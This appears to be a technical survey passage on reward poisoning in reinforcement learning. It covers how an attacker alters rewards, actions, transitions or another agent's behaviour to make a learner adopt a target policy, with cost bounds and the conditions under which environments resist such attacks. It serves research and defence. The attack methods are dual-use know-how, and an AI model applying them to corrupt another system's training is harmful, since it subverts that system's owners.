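An invertible matrix is square, so both players must use equally many actions in each state at each step. Targets without randomness always meet this requirement, since each player uses one action. If the payoffs must lie between −b and b, the chosen range must contain a value strictly between −Hb and Hb. Wu and colleagues prove that these two requirements are also sufficient, by building a suitable game from generalised rock-paper-scissors.

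As with a single agent, fixing the target policies makes the first two conditions linear. The designer minimises the cost over the new rewards, the Q-values and the state values v, subject to the following constraints:

- Each action the first player uses earns exactly v against the second player's target policy, and each unused action earns at most v − ι.
- Each action the second player uses costs it exactly v against the first player's target policy, and each unused action costs it at least v + ι.
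- Each Q-value is the current reward plus the expected value of the next state.

Here ι is a small margin. The program is convex if the cost is convex, and linear if the cost is ℓ1. It omits the invertibility condition, so Wu and colleagues then add a small random multiple of their rock-paper-scissors game to the rewards in each state. This preserves the target and makes the matrix invertible with probability 1.

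One test was to make a finger-guessing game fair. The first player's payoffs are 2 and −3 in the first row and −3 and 4 in the second. Both players choose their first action with probability 7/12, and the first player loses 1/12 per round on average. Changing the 2 to about 2.04 and each −3 to about −2.86 brings this average to zero without affecting how the players choose. The changes add up to 0.327, slightly less than the 0.333 needed to make the game fair by raising all four payoffs by 1/12.

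Wu and colleagues prove that, with a piecewise linear cost such as ℓ1, the cost of the reward change their algorithm finds exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most a constant times the largest margin used. They give no formula that bounds the cost by the target's shortfall, whereas Rakhsha and colleagues do for a single agent. In a test on a four-action game, the cost had converged once the margins were down to 0.0001. The algorithm took about ten seconds on a laptop for a one-step game with 512 actions per player.

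They also say that, with a cost such as ℓ1 and no limits on the value, the designer can solve one small problem per state and step, working backwards from the last step. But this can miss the lowest-cost solution, because raising one payoff in a later state may correct the choices in many earlier states at once, as in the example of a hundred rooms that all lead to B.

If the designer pays only for transfers that actually take place, he can steer the players of a one-step game to a deterministic target at no cost. He leaves the payoffs at the target unchanged and makes any player who departs from it worse off, so the players settle on the target and no money moves. This works for any deterministic target within the payoff limits, not just existing equilibria, because he can also take money from the players.

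### Rewards from a short list

*The Game Changer Problem* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses games with discrete payoffs, which Wu and colleagues had listed as an open problem. Every reward must come from a finite list, such as whole-dollar wages or the grades A to F. The designer no longer needs an artificial margin, because the smallest difference between two values on the list provides one.

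In a two-player zero-sum game, the designer can make a chosen pair of actions a strict Nash equilibrium, in which any player that departs alone does worse, if and only if the list of allowed rewards has at least three values. The first player's payoff at the target must be higher than it would be if the first player departed and lower than it would be if the second player departed. Such an equilibrium is always the only one. In games that need not be zero-sum, two values are enough to make each player's target action dominant. For example, a manager can pass each employee who takes the wanted action and fail each one who doesn't, whatever their colleagues do.

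Han and colleagues also give fast exact algorithms. In tests on random zero-sum games with six actions per player, the costs they found matched those from integer programming up to rounding error.

*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) studies a broader problem, in which a designer adjusts the parameters of a general-sum game to minimise the loss at its equilibrium, averaged over varying circumstances. This extends the gradient approach from single agents to groups.

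### Dominant actions or a single equilibrium

In the game with two service providers, the desired outcome, where the first agent chooses fast and the second chooses slow, is already a Nash equilibrium, but so is the reverse. To eliminate the reverse equilibrium, the designer only has to promise the first agent slightly more than 1 if both choose fast. Fast is then dominant for the first agent, and the second agent's best reply is slow. Making slow dominant for the second agent too requires promising that agent slightly more than 4 if both choose slow. In the ℓ1 norm, the total change in rewards is about 5 when both agents have dominant actions, compared with about 1 when the desired outcome is only made the unique equilibrium.

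The cheaper version relies on the second agent's judgement of the first. If it believes that the first agent will choose fast with probability q, it expects 4q + 2(1 − q) from slow and 3q + 6(1 − q) from fast. It therefore chooses slow only if q exceeds 0.8. The designer can lower this threshold by promising the second agent more:

| Promise to the second agent if both choose slow | Total promised to both agents | Probability of "fast" that the second agent must expect |
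|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | above 80% |
| 2 | 3 | above 67% |
| 3 | 4 | above 50% |
| 4 | 5 | above 0% |

A designer who cares only about payments should choose the last row, since he pays nothing in any row if both agents comply. But if the first agent chooses slow by accident 5% of the time, the promise of 4 costs the designer 0.2 per round on average, and Monderer and Tennenholtz's promise of 10 would cost him 0.5. A designer who wants to keep the change small, such as an attacker trying to avoid notice, has to weigh the smaller change needed for a single equilibrium against the risk that the agents misjudge each other.

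Dominance also requires more conditions as the group grows. With ten agents and two actions each, every agent's target action has to be better in all 512 combinations of the others' actions, while a Nash equilibrium requires only one comparison per agent. Wu and colleagues point out that mixed policies generally cannot be dominant, so a designer who wants agents to randomise has to rely on equilibrium, in which each agent is indifferent among the actions it uses.

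A promise of payment may no longer be free in a game with several moves if the designer sees only the moves actually made. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) describes such a game, in which two players can cooperate for a high payoff. To make cooperation dominant for the second player, the designer would have to offer payments that he also owes when both cooperate.

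## Agents that learn while their rewards are being changed

Most of the agents so far have planned with a finished list of rewards. A learning agent starts without one and has to try actions to find out what rewards they bring and where they lead, while the designer alters the rewards it sees. The change that has the least cost with a planner can then have a very high cost with a learner.

### Measuring success and cost over time

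A learner may never settle on a single policy, so the designer cannot simply ask whether it has adopted the target. Rakhsha and colleagues count how often it departs from the target and how much the designer changes along the way. After T steps, the average mismatch is

AvgMiss(T) = (1/T) · (number of steps on which the agent's action differs from the target's),

and the average cost is

AvgCost(T) = (1/T) · (Σ |r′ₜ − rₜ|^p)^(1/p), with the sum over the T steps,

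where rₜ is the original reward at step t and r′ₜ the one the agent sees. The designer wants the average mismatch to go to zero, which means that the number of departures grows more slowly than T.

With p = 1, the average cost is the average change per step, which Rakhsha and colleagues consider the most relevant measure for a learner. Higher values of p can be misleading because the average cost can go to zero even if the designer never stops changing rewards. With p = 2, for example, changing every reward by 0.7 has an average cost of 0.7/√T, which shrinks as T grows.

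### Why the designer should leave the target's rewards alone

Suppose the designer computes altered rewards in advance so that the target policy outperforms every other policy by a margin, and gives the agent these rewards for as long as it learns. The agent then faces an ordinary MDP whose best policy is the target, so a competent learner will take other actions less and less often.

As the earlier comparison of cost measures suggested, changing the target policy's rewards then costs the designer something at every step, while cutting other rewards does so only when the agent departs from the target.

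For the two-state example, the table compares four reward changes from earlier sections, each of which gives the target a margin of 0.1 in Q-values. Assume that under each change the agent departs from the target 100 times by staying in A, then goes to B and stays there for the rest of the 10,000 steps.

| Reward change | Largest change to one reward | Change per step in B | Total over 10,000 steps |
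|---|---|---|---|
| Lower "stay" in A by 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 65 |
| Smallest ℓ2 change | 0.357 | 0.321 | about 3,220 |
| Smallest ℓ∞ change | 0.325 | 0.325 | 3,250 |
| Raise "stay" in B by 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.722 | about 7,150 |

The smallest ℓ∞ change alters each reward by at most half the size of the cut, but its total cost is 50 times as high, and the difference grows with time. If the number of departures from the chosen policy grows in proportion to √T and reaches 1,000 in a million steps, the cut costs 650 in total, while adding reward in B costs more than 720,000.

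### The theorem and its conditions

The argument works only if the learner's departures from the chosen policy become rare, so Rakhsha and colleagues assume a no-regret learner. For an agent that aims to maximize its average reward, regret after T steps is T times the best policy's average reward, minus the total reward the agent collected. A learner is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than T.

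Every departure from the target adds to the regret. After the cut, staying in A gives a reward of 0.35 per step and staying in B gives 0.5, so each extra step in A adds 0.15 to the regret. The 100 stays in A add 15, and the step on which the agent moves to B for no reward adds 0.5, for a total of 15.5. A limit on regret therefore also limits the number of departures.

In general, summing the Q-value gaps of all the agent's actions gives its expected regret, apart from a correction that depends only on where the agent starts and ends. This correction is at most 2‖V‖∞, where V lists the target policy's values, measured relative to its average reward. A score margin of ε means that each departure has a gap of at least ε/μmax, where μmax is the largest occupancy of the departure state under any neighbour policy. The expected number of departures is therefore at most

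K = (μmax/ε) · (expected regret + 2‖V‖∞).

The theorem of Rakhsha and colleagues follows. If the designer lowers each off-target reward by its shortfall χ and changes nothing else, then

expected AvgMiss(T) ≤ K/T and expected AvgCost(T) ≤ ‖χ‖∞ · K^(1/p)/T.

With p = 1, the total change grows no faster than the regret does.

The theorem still assumes that the agent visits every state under every policy and that the designer knows the original rewards and transitions. It also requires the learner's regret guarantee to hold in the altered MDP. The two-state example violates the first assumption, but the counting argument still works there. With a margin of 0.15 in average reward, K is (15.5 + 1)/0.15 = 110, slightly more than the 100 departures we assumed.

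A penalty larger than the smallest one that secures a margin can have a lower total cost over time. Suppose the agent's total regret from staying in A can reach 15, whatever the penalty. A penalty of 0.65 then allows 100 stays, for a total cost of 65. A penalty of 0.8 allows 50 stays and costs 40, and a penalty of 1.5 allows 15 stays and costs 22.5. But a larger penalty is easier to notice, and it may also increase the regret, because a learner facing a wider range of rewards can lose more while it explores.

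### Learners that never stop exploring

For discounting agents, Rakhsha and colleagues count suboptimal steps instead of measuring regret. A step is suboptimal if the agent takes an action that no nearly optimal policy would take. If the target policy outperforms every other policy by the margin, these are exactly the steps on which the agent departs from the target, so the average mismatch is the number of suboptimal steps divided by T.

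That number does not always grow slowly. A Q-learning agent often explores at a constant rate, so it keeps departing from the target even after its estimates are right. Suppose the agent in the example has learned the target but picks an action at random on one step in ten. Over 10,000 steps it departs about 500 times. The designer changes the reward on only about 25 of these steps, when the agent stays in A, because the original rewards already make the other departures, which are returns from B, unattractive. His total cost is about 16.

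Simulations on the four-state chain and the nine-state navigation task from the earlier experiments show both patterns. Against the no-regret algorithm UCRL, the average mismatch and the average cost kept falling. Against Q-learning with an exploration rate of 0.001, both levelled off. When the designer could also change what the target's own actions led to, the total cost grew in proportion to time, as the argument implies. The results are averages over 20 runs. Rakhsha and colleagues note that these results do not show which types of learning algorithm are most vulnerable.

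### Rewards that follow the learner's progress

A designer who fixes the altered rewards in advance has to wait for the agent to discover them. He can do better if he sees what the agent currently believes. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, call a change non-adaptive if it depends only on the current state, action and next state, and adaptive if it also depends on the learner's internal state. (The lead author is Xuezhou Zhang, not the Zhang who worked with Parkes.) Their learner uses Q-learning, which updates its estimate for an action after each step:

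new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · (reward + γ · highest estimate in the next state).

The learning rate α determines how much weight the latest experience gets.

Suppose a Q-learning agent in the example starts with all its estimates at zero, has a learning rate of 0.9, explores on one step in ten, and happens to stay in A first. Under the fixed cut it receives a reward of 0.35, so its estimate for staying rises to 0.315. Its estimate for going is still zero, so it keeps staying until it goes by chance, which takes 20 steps on average. A designer who can see the estimates could instead give it a reward of −0.1. The estimate for staying would then fall to −0.09, and the agent would go at the next opportunity. This takes a single change of 1.1, larger than any in the fixed scheme.

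### Why waiting can take exponentially long

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chain of states that has a goal at its right end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The attacker wants the agent to move right everywhere except in the left-most state, where it should walk into the wall. The agent can learn to do this only by visiting the left-most state, but in every other state the target policy moves it right, away from there.

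Suppose the agent starts next to the goal, already moves right in the other states, and explores on one step in ten. It then moves left with probability 0.05. Getting from the first state to the second takes 20 steps on average. Getting from the second to the third takes 400, because a move to the right sends the agent back to the first state, and getting from the third to the fourth takes 7,620. Each further state multiplies the wait by about 19.

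To show that a non-adaptive attack can succeed, Zhang and colleagues build the rewards from chosen Q-values, as in the upper bound of Ma and colleagues. Their bound on the time the learner needs is proportional to the fifth power of the covering time, which is how long the agent can take to try every action in every state. With this kind of exploration, the covering time can grow exponentially with the number of states |S|.

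This is an upper bound, so it does not prove that every non-adaptive attack takes exponentially long. A fixed reward scheme is slow on the chain, but it could work quickly in an environment where chance regularly takes the agent to every state.

### How an adaptive designer avoids the wait

Zhang and colleagues prove a faster rate for an attacker who knows the environment and sees the learner's table of estimates. The proof has three parts:

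- **Within one state:** each visit lets the attacker push one estimate above or below the others. If the agent explores with probability q, he needs at most |A|/(1 − q) visits on average to make it prefer the wanted action.
- **Between states:** the attacker first teaches the agent a temporary policy that leads to a remote state, teaches the target action there, and then moves on to the next state. He does not have to wait for chance to bring the agent there.
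- **Order:** he starts with the states farthest from the start, so that the agent does not have to pass through states he has already dealt with to reach the later ones.

Let k be the number of states in which the attacker cares what the agent does, H the maximum length of an episode, and D the longest expected travel time between two states along the best route, including exploration. The expected number of steps before the agent has the target policy is then at most

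k · |S||A|H/(1 − q) + |A|/(1 − q) · (|A|/q)^k · D.

The factor |A|/q arises because a state whose final action is already in place might block the route to another state. The agent may then get past it only when exploration picks the right action, which happens with probability at least q/|A|. The bound allows for such blocking whatever the order of the states, so it does not use the advantage of starting with the farthest state.

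In grid worlds, D is at most proportional to |S|², so the bound is polynomial in |S| if episodes are not too long and k grows no faster than the logarithm of |S|. The theorem therefore shows that an attacker can quickly change a few decisions in a large world. But with two actions and an exploration rate of 0.1, each extra target state multiplies the second term by 20, so ten multiply it by about 10¹³. For a target that prescribes an action in every state, the bound is itself exponential.

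It also assumes that the attacker can change each reward by as much as needed. Zhang and colleagues separately derive limits on the size of each change below which no attack works.

### What the adaptive attacks achieved

The experiments support the adaptive attack's speed advantage more clearly than the theorem does. In a five-state chain, the learner lacked the full target policy for an average of 9,430 of 100,000 steps under the non-adaptive attack, with changes of at most 0.2. The waits calculated above for the four states before the goal add up to 8,040 steps. The adaptive attack, with changes of up to 1, needed about 30 steps. When Zhang and colleagues improved it by training a second learner to choose the changes, it needed 13.

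The adaptive attacker in this comparison could also make larger changes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting. When both kinds of attack had a limit of 0.1, the adaptive one was no better. A fairer test used chains with 3 to 12 states and gave every attack a limit of 2. The time taken by the best non-adaptive attack found grew roughly exponentially with the number of states, while the adaptive attacks' time grew only linearly, which is slower than their bound allows.

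On a grid of 100 cells, the hand-designed adaptive attack took about 1,000 steps to install the longer of two target policies, and the improved version took about 500. The second learner never produced all the target actions when it was trained without the hand-designed attack as a starting point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it did not explore enough to find the few states that mattered.

Rakhsha and colleagues point out that Zhang and colleagues do not measure the total change to the rewards, so the speed results do not show whether an adaptive attack requires less total change. The fixed scheme requires no knowledge of the learner's algorithm, while the adaptive one needs the learner's estimates at every step. The history-dependent rewards of Huang and colleagues lie between the two.

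### Deep reinforcement learning in 2023

All these results apply to environments small enough to list every state. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to handle larger environments, where designers cannot compute a shortfall for each action or rely on a regret bound. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) studies an attacker who has a target policy and sees the agent's state and action at each step, but does not know the agent's algorithm, the rewards or the transitions.

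This scheme is the simplest form of the penalty-only principle. The attacker lowers the reward in proportion to the distance between the agent's action and the target policy's, up to Δ. With discrete actions, the distance is 0 or 1.

They assume that the learner is efficient, instead of assuming a regret bound. This means that in a suitable class of environments, its actions during training are on average within a small distance δ of the optimal ones, except with a small probability f. If the altered environment belongs to that class and the target policy is optimal in it, the average distance from the target is at most δ + f, and the total change over T steps is at most (δ + f) · T · Δ.

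When δ and f are both 0.05, the attacker changes rewards by at most a tenth as much as one who alters every reward by Δ. The average change goes to zero only if δ and f do. The weak point is the assumption that the learner can master the altered environment, which Xu and Singh support with experiments but do not prove.

The experiments used two standard simulated tasks, with ten runs per setting. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to get up a hill, and the learner trained for 240,000 steps. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot has to run, and the learner trained for 600,000 steps. The target policies ranged from random behaviour to expert play. When the penalty was large enough, the agents stayed close to the target for most of their training. When it was too small, they sometimes behaved much as they would have without an attack, presumably because the target was still not their best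 policy. The total change to the rewards did not always increase with the penalty, since larger penalties also made the agents depart from the target less often.

Xu and Singh compared this with a scheme that also rewards the agent for every target action. That scheme steered the agents about equally well but needed a much larger total change in rewards. With the same limit on the total change, it did worse because it reached the limit early in training. The agent then received the original rewards for the actions it had learned to prefer and soon corrected its estimates.

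Penalties keep affecting the agent for longer after they are removed than bonuses do, because an agent that avoids an action rarely finds out that its reward is high again. In the two-state example, the agent notices at the next step if the designer stops adding reward in B, but it notices that the penalty for staying in A is gone only when it next stays there.

Xu and Singh describe the total change as limited, but the individual changes were not small. In their tests with a limited total, the maximum penalty was 3 in MountainCar, where the ordinary reward is −1 per step, and 50 in HalfCheetah. Both tasks predate the current generation of models, so the results are early evidence that the principle also works with neural networks, but they don't show how well it would work on much larger systems.

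### Influence through another agent's behaviour

An attacker who cannot edit the rewards can sometimes still change what the agent encounters. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who controls a second agent. The learner's rewards and transitions depend on what both agents do. The attacker wants to make the target policy the learner's best response while changing the second agent's usual behaviour as little as possible.

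In the simplest case, the second agent chooses a or b, and usually chooses a. The learner gets 1 for matching that choice, 0 for failing to match it and r for doing nothing, which is what the attacker wants it to do. The attacker can only make the second agent less predictable, whereas one who could edit rewards would just raise r above 1. Even if the second agent plays a and b equally often, the learner gets 0.5 on average by guessing. The attacker can therefore make doing nothing better than guessing by a margin of ε only if r is at least 0.5 + ε. If r is 0.7 and the margin is 0.1, the second agent has to play b at least 40% of the time.

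The restriction also makes the computation harder. A designer with free use of rewards can always induce a deterministic target, but Mohammadi and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to decide whether this attacker can. Any attack that does succeed has a cost of at least

((1 − γ)/2) · ‖χ‖∞ / (‖R‖∞ + γ‖V‖∞),

where χ is the target's shortfall without a margin, R lists the learner's rewards and V lists the values of the target policy, both under the second agent's usual behaviour. The rewards and values appear in the denominator because the attacker can only shift weight between outcomes that already exist. When those outcomes differ little, even a large change in the second agent's behaviour has little effect. If that behaviour doesn't affect the transitions and the learner visits every state under the target policy, the cheapest attack is easy to compute.

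For other cases, a search changes the second agent's policy in small steps and recalculates how often the learner visits each state. In a two-agent version of the navigation task and in an inventory problem, this search found lower-cost attacks than either simple hand-written policies or a search that took large steps. The attack became harder when the learner optimised less exactly or when the attacker controlled the second agent only part of the time. In some of these settings the search found no solution.

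Mohammadi and colleagues also trained neural policies in two small tasks where the learner must approach a goal while the second agent gets in its way. They tested each attack on newly trained learners, and the method generally worked better than simple baselines when it gave enough weight to inducing the target. In all these tests, the second agent's policy was fixed before the learner started training, so the learner still faced an unchanging environment, as it does under a fixed penalty.

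## Targets that cannot be induced cheaply

So far in this report, the designer could usually change any reward by any amount. Every target policy could then be induced, and the total cost stayed low once the learner rarely departed from the target. Many designers are more restricted. A system may reject large changes to a reward, ratings may have to lie between one and five stars, a learner may estimate an action's reward from those of similar actions, and some attackers can change only where actions lead. Under each of these restrictions, some targets cannot be induced, or the cost of inducing them grows with every step.

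### A cap on each change

Suppose an attacker can change each reward by at most Δ. Zhang and colleagues calculated how large Δ has to be for an attack to succeed. Their agent uses Q-learning and keeps trying every action in every state. Its learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

A change of Δ at every step is worth Δ/(1 − γ) over the agent's lifetime. Zhang and colleagues prove that, whatever the attacker does within the cap, the agent's estimates eventually stay within Δ/(1 − γ) of the optimal Q-values under the original rewards. The attacker therefore cannot overturn a lead of more than twice that amount. This gives two thresholds below which attacks fail, and a construction gives a third above which they succeed:

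- **Δ₁** is (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest lead that the best action has over the second-best in any state. Below it, the agent ends up with its original optimal policy.
- **Δ₂** is (1 − γ)/2 times the largest amount by which the target's action falls short of the best action in any state. Below it, the agent ends up departing from the target in at least one state.
- **Δ₃** is (1 + γ)/2 times that same shortfall. Above it, the attacker can make the agent prefer the target's actions at all but a finite number of steps.

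The two-state example meets the conditions if the agent explores forever and its learning rate shrinks in this way. An optimal agent would lose 1.9 by going from A and 0.4 by staying in B, which gives the following thresholds.

| Cap on each change | Guaranteed outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | The agent keeps its original policy |
| 0.02 to 0.095 | The agent does not adopt the target, but may not keep its original policy either |
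| 0.095 to 1.805 | None |
| Above 1.805 | The attacker can induce the target |

In this example, Δ₃ is 19 times Δ₂, and with a discount factor of 0.99 it would be 199 times Δ₂. The exact limit for an attacker who uses the same reward changes throughout is 0.275, the smallest ℓ∞ change without a margin.

Here the construction, which computes rewards from chosen Q-values, needs much less than Δ₃. It makes the target as good as its alternatives without changing any reward by more than 0.455. Zhang and colleagues have to allow for worlds where an action's Q-value must rise while the next state's value falls, so the reward has to make up for both. In this case the next state's value also rises, which provides part of the increase in the Q-value.

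The cap also affects the total cost over time. If it is above 0.5, the attacker can lower the reward for staying in A and raise the reward for going by the same amount, so he changes rewards only when the agent is in A, which is rare once it has settled in B. If the cap is between 0.275 and 0.5, he also has to add reward in B at every step. At a cap of 0.4, he has to add at least 0.122 per step, or about 1,220 over 10,000 steps.

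Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action leads by a wide margin. This helps if the limit on the attacker's changes is fixed in absolute terms. But if the limit is proportional to the rewards, such as a tenth of each reward's usual size, multiplying all the rewards by ten gives no protection.

### Rewards that must stay within a range

An attacker who tampers with ratings or scores has to keep each one within its usual range. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that plays T episodes of H steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. The attacker again leaves the target's own rewards alone. He can reduce the reward for an unwanted action only to 0, which may not be enough to deter the learner if the action leads to a better state.

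The proof uses a world with two states and two steps per episode. Staying gives 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, and moving to the other state gives 1. The target is to stay in both states, which earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 from the first state. An agent that moves to the second state and stays there still earns 0.6 if the attacker cuts the reward for moving to 0. To make the target earn more, the attacker would have to push that reward below −0.1.

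He could also raise the reward for staying in the first state to 0.35, so that the target earns 0.7. But he would then pay 0.2 in every episode that starts there, for as long as the agent follows the target.

This result does not protect every environment. In the running example, the designer only has to cut the reward for staying in A from 1 to just under 0.45, which is within the range. He would fail if the target were going back and forth between A and B, because that policy earns 0 at every step and no alternative can earn less.

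Rangi and colleagues also consider an attacker who intercepts the agent's action and carries out a different one. Changing actions alone does not work in their example either. When the agent tries to leave the first state, the attacker can make it stay, but trying to leave then earns exactly as much as staying, so the agent has no reason to prefer staying.

An attacker who can change both the agent's actions and its rewards always succeeds if the target's actions have positive expected rewards. Whenever the agent departs from the target, the attacker carries out the target's action instead and reports a reward of 0, so the departure leads to the same next state as the target's action would but earns nothing. The attacker does not need to know the rewards or the transitions. If the learner's regret grows in proportion to √T, so does the total cost of the attack, apart from logarithmic factors.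 Rangi and colleagues point out that an existing robust algorithm, BARBAR-RL, would withstand an attack whose total cost grew more slowly than √T, so no attack with such a cost can work on all learners of this kind.

If the rewards can take any value, changing them is enough, and the total cost is again of order √T. Rangi and colleagues' attacker still knows neither the rewards nor the transitions, but he keeps upper and lower confidence limits on the mean reward of every action in every state. When the agent departs from the target, he reports

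[lower limit for the target's action] − ε − (steps left) · [highest upper limit anywhere − lowest lower limit anywhere].

With this reward, departing from the target is worse than following it, even if departing leads to the best rewards for the rest of the episode and following leads to the worst. In the example with 0.25 and 0.6, an attacker who knew the mean rewards but not the transitions would report −0.5 − ε for moving from the first state, although any reward below −0.1 would be enough. He changes the reward by about 0.4 more per departure because he doesn't know where moving leads.

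A system's owner could block this attack by rejecting rewards outside the normal range. The attacker would then be limited to targets he can induce with rewards in that range, unless he could also interfere with the agent's actions.

### Rewards that depend on features

A learner with too many states to list usually describes each action in each state by d numbers, called features, and estimates how the reward depends on them. In a linear MDP, the expected reward is φ(s, a) · θ, where φ(s, a) is the vector of features and θ is a vector of weights. The transition probabilities are also linear in the features. The small worlds of the earlier sections are a special case, with a separate feature for each state-action pair. With fewer features, a designer who changes the learner's estimates for one action also changes its estimates for others.

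Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues ask when an attacker can make a learner follow the target in almost all of T episodes at a total cost that grows more slowly than T. They answer this with a convex program. For each step h of an episode, the attacker chooses altered weights θ′ₕ:

maximise ε over θ′₁, …, θ′_H, subject to three conditions:

- In every state that the target visits, the Q-value of its action exceeds that of every other action by at least ε.
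- The target's own rewards do not change, so φ(s, π†(s)) · θ′ₕ = φ(s, π†(s)) · θₕ in every state that the target visits.
- The ℓ2 norm of θ′ₕ is at most √d.

The largest possible ε, written ε\*, is the widest margin by which the attacker can make the target the best policy without changing rewards while the agent follows it. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that if ε\* is positive, a cheap attack exists for every no-regret learner. If ε\* is zero or negative, they classify the environment as intrinsically robust. In the example of Rangi and colleagues, ε\* is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

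### Two cases with a single step

The following made-up cases each have one state and one step, so an action's Q-value is just its reward.

Suppose the target action has features (0.5, 0.5) and two other actions have features (1, 0) and (0, 1). With weights θ₁ and θ₂, the other actions earn θ₁ and θ₂, and the target earns their average. An average is never higher than both numbers, so no weights make the target strictly best. The attacker can at most create a three-way tie by making the weights equal, so ε\* is 0. He would fail even if he changed the rewards at every step.

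In the other case, the target's features are (0.5, 0), the only alternative has features (1, 0), and θ₁ is 0.4, so the target earns 0.2 and the alternative 0.4. Keeping the target's reward at 0.2 fixes θ₁ at 0.4, so ε\* is −0.2. The target earns more than the alternative only if θ₁ is negative, because half of a negative number is higher than the whole. With θ₁ = −0.1, for example, the target earns −0.05 and the alternative −0.1. The designer then has to lower the target's reward by 0.25 every time the agent takes it, which adds up to 2,500 over 10,000 episodes. Any negative θ₁ requires a change of more than 0.2 each time, so the total change grows in proportion to T.

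This protection depends on the learner using the features. A learner that keeps a separate average for each action would be easy to steer in the second case. The designer would report 0.1 instead of 0.4 whenever the learner tried the alternative, and the learner would soon stop trying it. Such a learner can also be no-regret, so a negative ε\* means only that at least one no-regret learner resists low-cost attacks.

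### Why the sign of the gap decides

If ε\* is positive, the attacker calculates the reward from the altered weights whenever the agent departs from the target, and leaves the other rewards unchanged. The target is then the best policy by a margin of ε\*, so a no-regret learner rarely departs from it. The limit on the weights also limits the attacker's cost for each departure.

For the other direction, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues need only one no-regret learner that resists. They use LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm for linear MDPs. It fits Q-values to its past data by regularised least squares, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose that ε\* is negative and a cheap attack still succeeds. The proof then derives a contradiction:

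1. The learner follows the target in almost every episode, so it sees each of the target's state-action pairs a number of times proportional to T.
2. The attacker's changes add up to much less than T. Spread over so many observations, they have a vanishing effect on the learner's estimates for the target's actions, which approach the true values.
3. The learner still prefers the target's actions, although their uncertainty bonuses have shrunk to almost nothing. So its estimates for the other actions cannot be noticeably higher.
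4. The learner's weights can be split into a part that determines the target's rewards and a perpendicular part that affects only other actions. Combining the true values of the first part with the learner's estimate of the second gives weights that satisfy the program with ε of at least 0, which contradicts the assumption.

To keep the recovered weights within the norm limit, the proof uses a version of LSVI-UCB whose regularisation grows with the square root of the number of episodes, rather than staying constant as in the original algorithm. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that the modified version is still no-regret, but they describe the learner as plain LSVI-UCB, which slightly overstates what they prove.

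The argument for ε\* = 0 is weaker because it covers only attackers who use rewards of the program's own form, with altered linear weights and unchanged rewards for the target. It does not rule out attacks that change the rewards in other ways. For instance, if two actions have identical features, ε\* cannot be positive, and the learner's behavior may depend on how it breaks ties.

In the case with the three-way tie, LSVI-UCB's total for an action is a linear estimate plus a bonus that is a norm of the features, so the total is a convex function of the features. For any reward changes, the total for (0.5, 0.5) is therefore below the average of the totals for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the learner chooses one of those instead. The only exception is when the totals reach the algorithm's upper limit, which can happen early on.

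### Extensions and experiments

The program can also handle a set of permitted actions in each state if all the permitted policies visit the same states. Otherwise the attacker has to solve the program separately for each permitted policy, because the learner might prefer one that leads to states where the attack fails. A similar difficulty made permitted sets hard in the earlier section.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also give an attack for someone who knows the features but not the rewards or transitions. For roughly the first √T of T episodes, the attacker steers the learner with estimated rewards, which adds to the cost even when the learner follows the target, and records what the target earns. The attacker then uses this record to set penalties for the other actions. The total cost grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. Over a million episodes, T^(3/4) is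 about 32,000, compared with 1,000 for √T, although constants would change both numbers. The guarantee also assumes, among other things, a particular type of learner and a known set of states that the learner never leaves. If this method fails, another attack might still work.

They tested the program's predictions on the two simulated tasks that Xu and Singh used, Half-Cheetah and MountainCar, and on Pendulum, where the agent balances a pendulum upright. The target policies were to run the robot backwards, drive the car up the opposite hill and hold the pendulum at 90 degrees. Because these tasks are not linear, they used CTRL to learn features that make the tasks approximately linear. The learned features varied between runs, and the program classed the same task as vulnerable with some features and robust with others. They collected 100 environments of each class, trained learners for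 up to 20,000 episodes, and checked whether the total reward change levelled off and whether the learner's policy approached the target.

| Task | Vulnerable: change levelled off | Vulnerable: policy approached target | Robust: change kept growing | Robust: policy did not approach target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

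The predictions were nearly always right for environments classed as vulnerable. Among those classed as robust, the attack succeeded in 5% to 12% by one measure or the other. The second measure is indirect, because it compares the weights of two neural networks, and networks with different weights can behave alike. The results are for learned linear versions of the tasks. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say that the prediction may not hold for the original task, though their conclusion claims that it does. The same task can fall into either class depending on the features the learner uses, so an owner could not call a task safe without also fixing those features.

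### Changing where actions lead

Some attackers can change transitions more easily than rewards. Rakhsha and colleagues give the example of inventory management, where supply and demand determine the transitions. But they find that an attack on transitions alone may be impossible, however much the attacker changes them.

In the two-state example, an agent that always chooses to stay earns 1 at each step in A and 0.5 at each step in B. If it starts in A, it earns 1 at the first step and at least 0.5 at every later step, whatever the transitions are, for a total value of at least 1 + 0.9 · 5 = 5.5. An agent that follows the target earns nothing at the first step and at most 0.5 at every later step, for a total value of at most 4.5. Changing the transitions therefore cannot make the target the better policy.

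In general, the attacker can make an unwanted action lead to worse states, but can't change its immediate reward. In their longer paper, Rakhsha and colleagues construct an attack that moves probability from the best next states to the worst one, judging states by their value V under the target policy. Each next state has to keep at least a fraction δ of its original probability, so that the agent can still reach every state. The most that this can lower the Q-value of an unwanted action a in state s is

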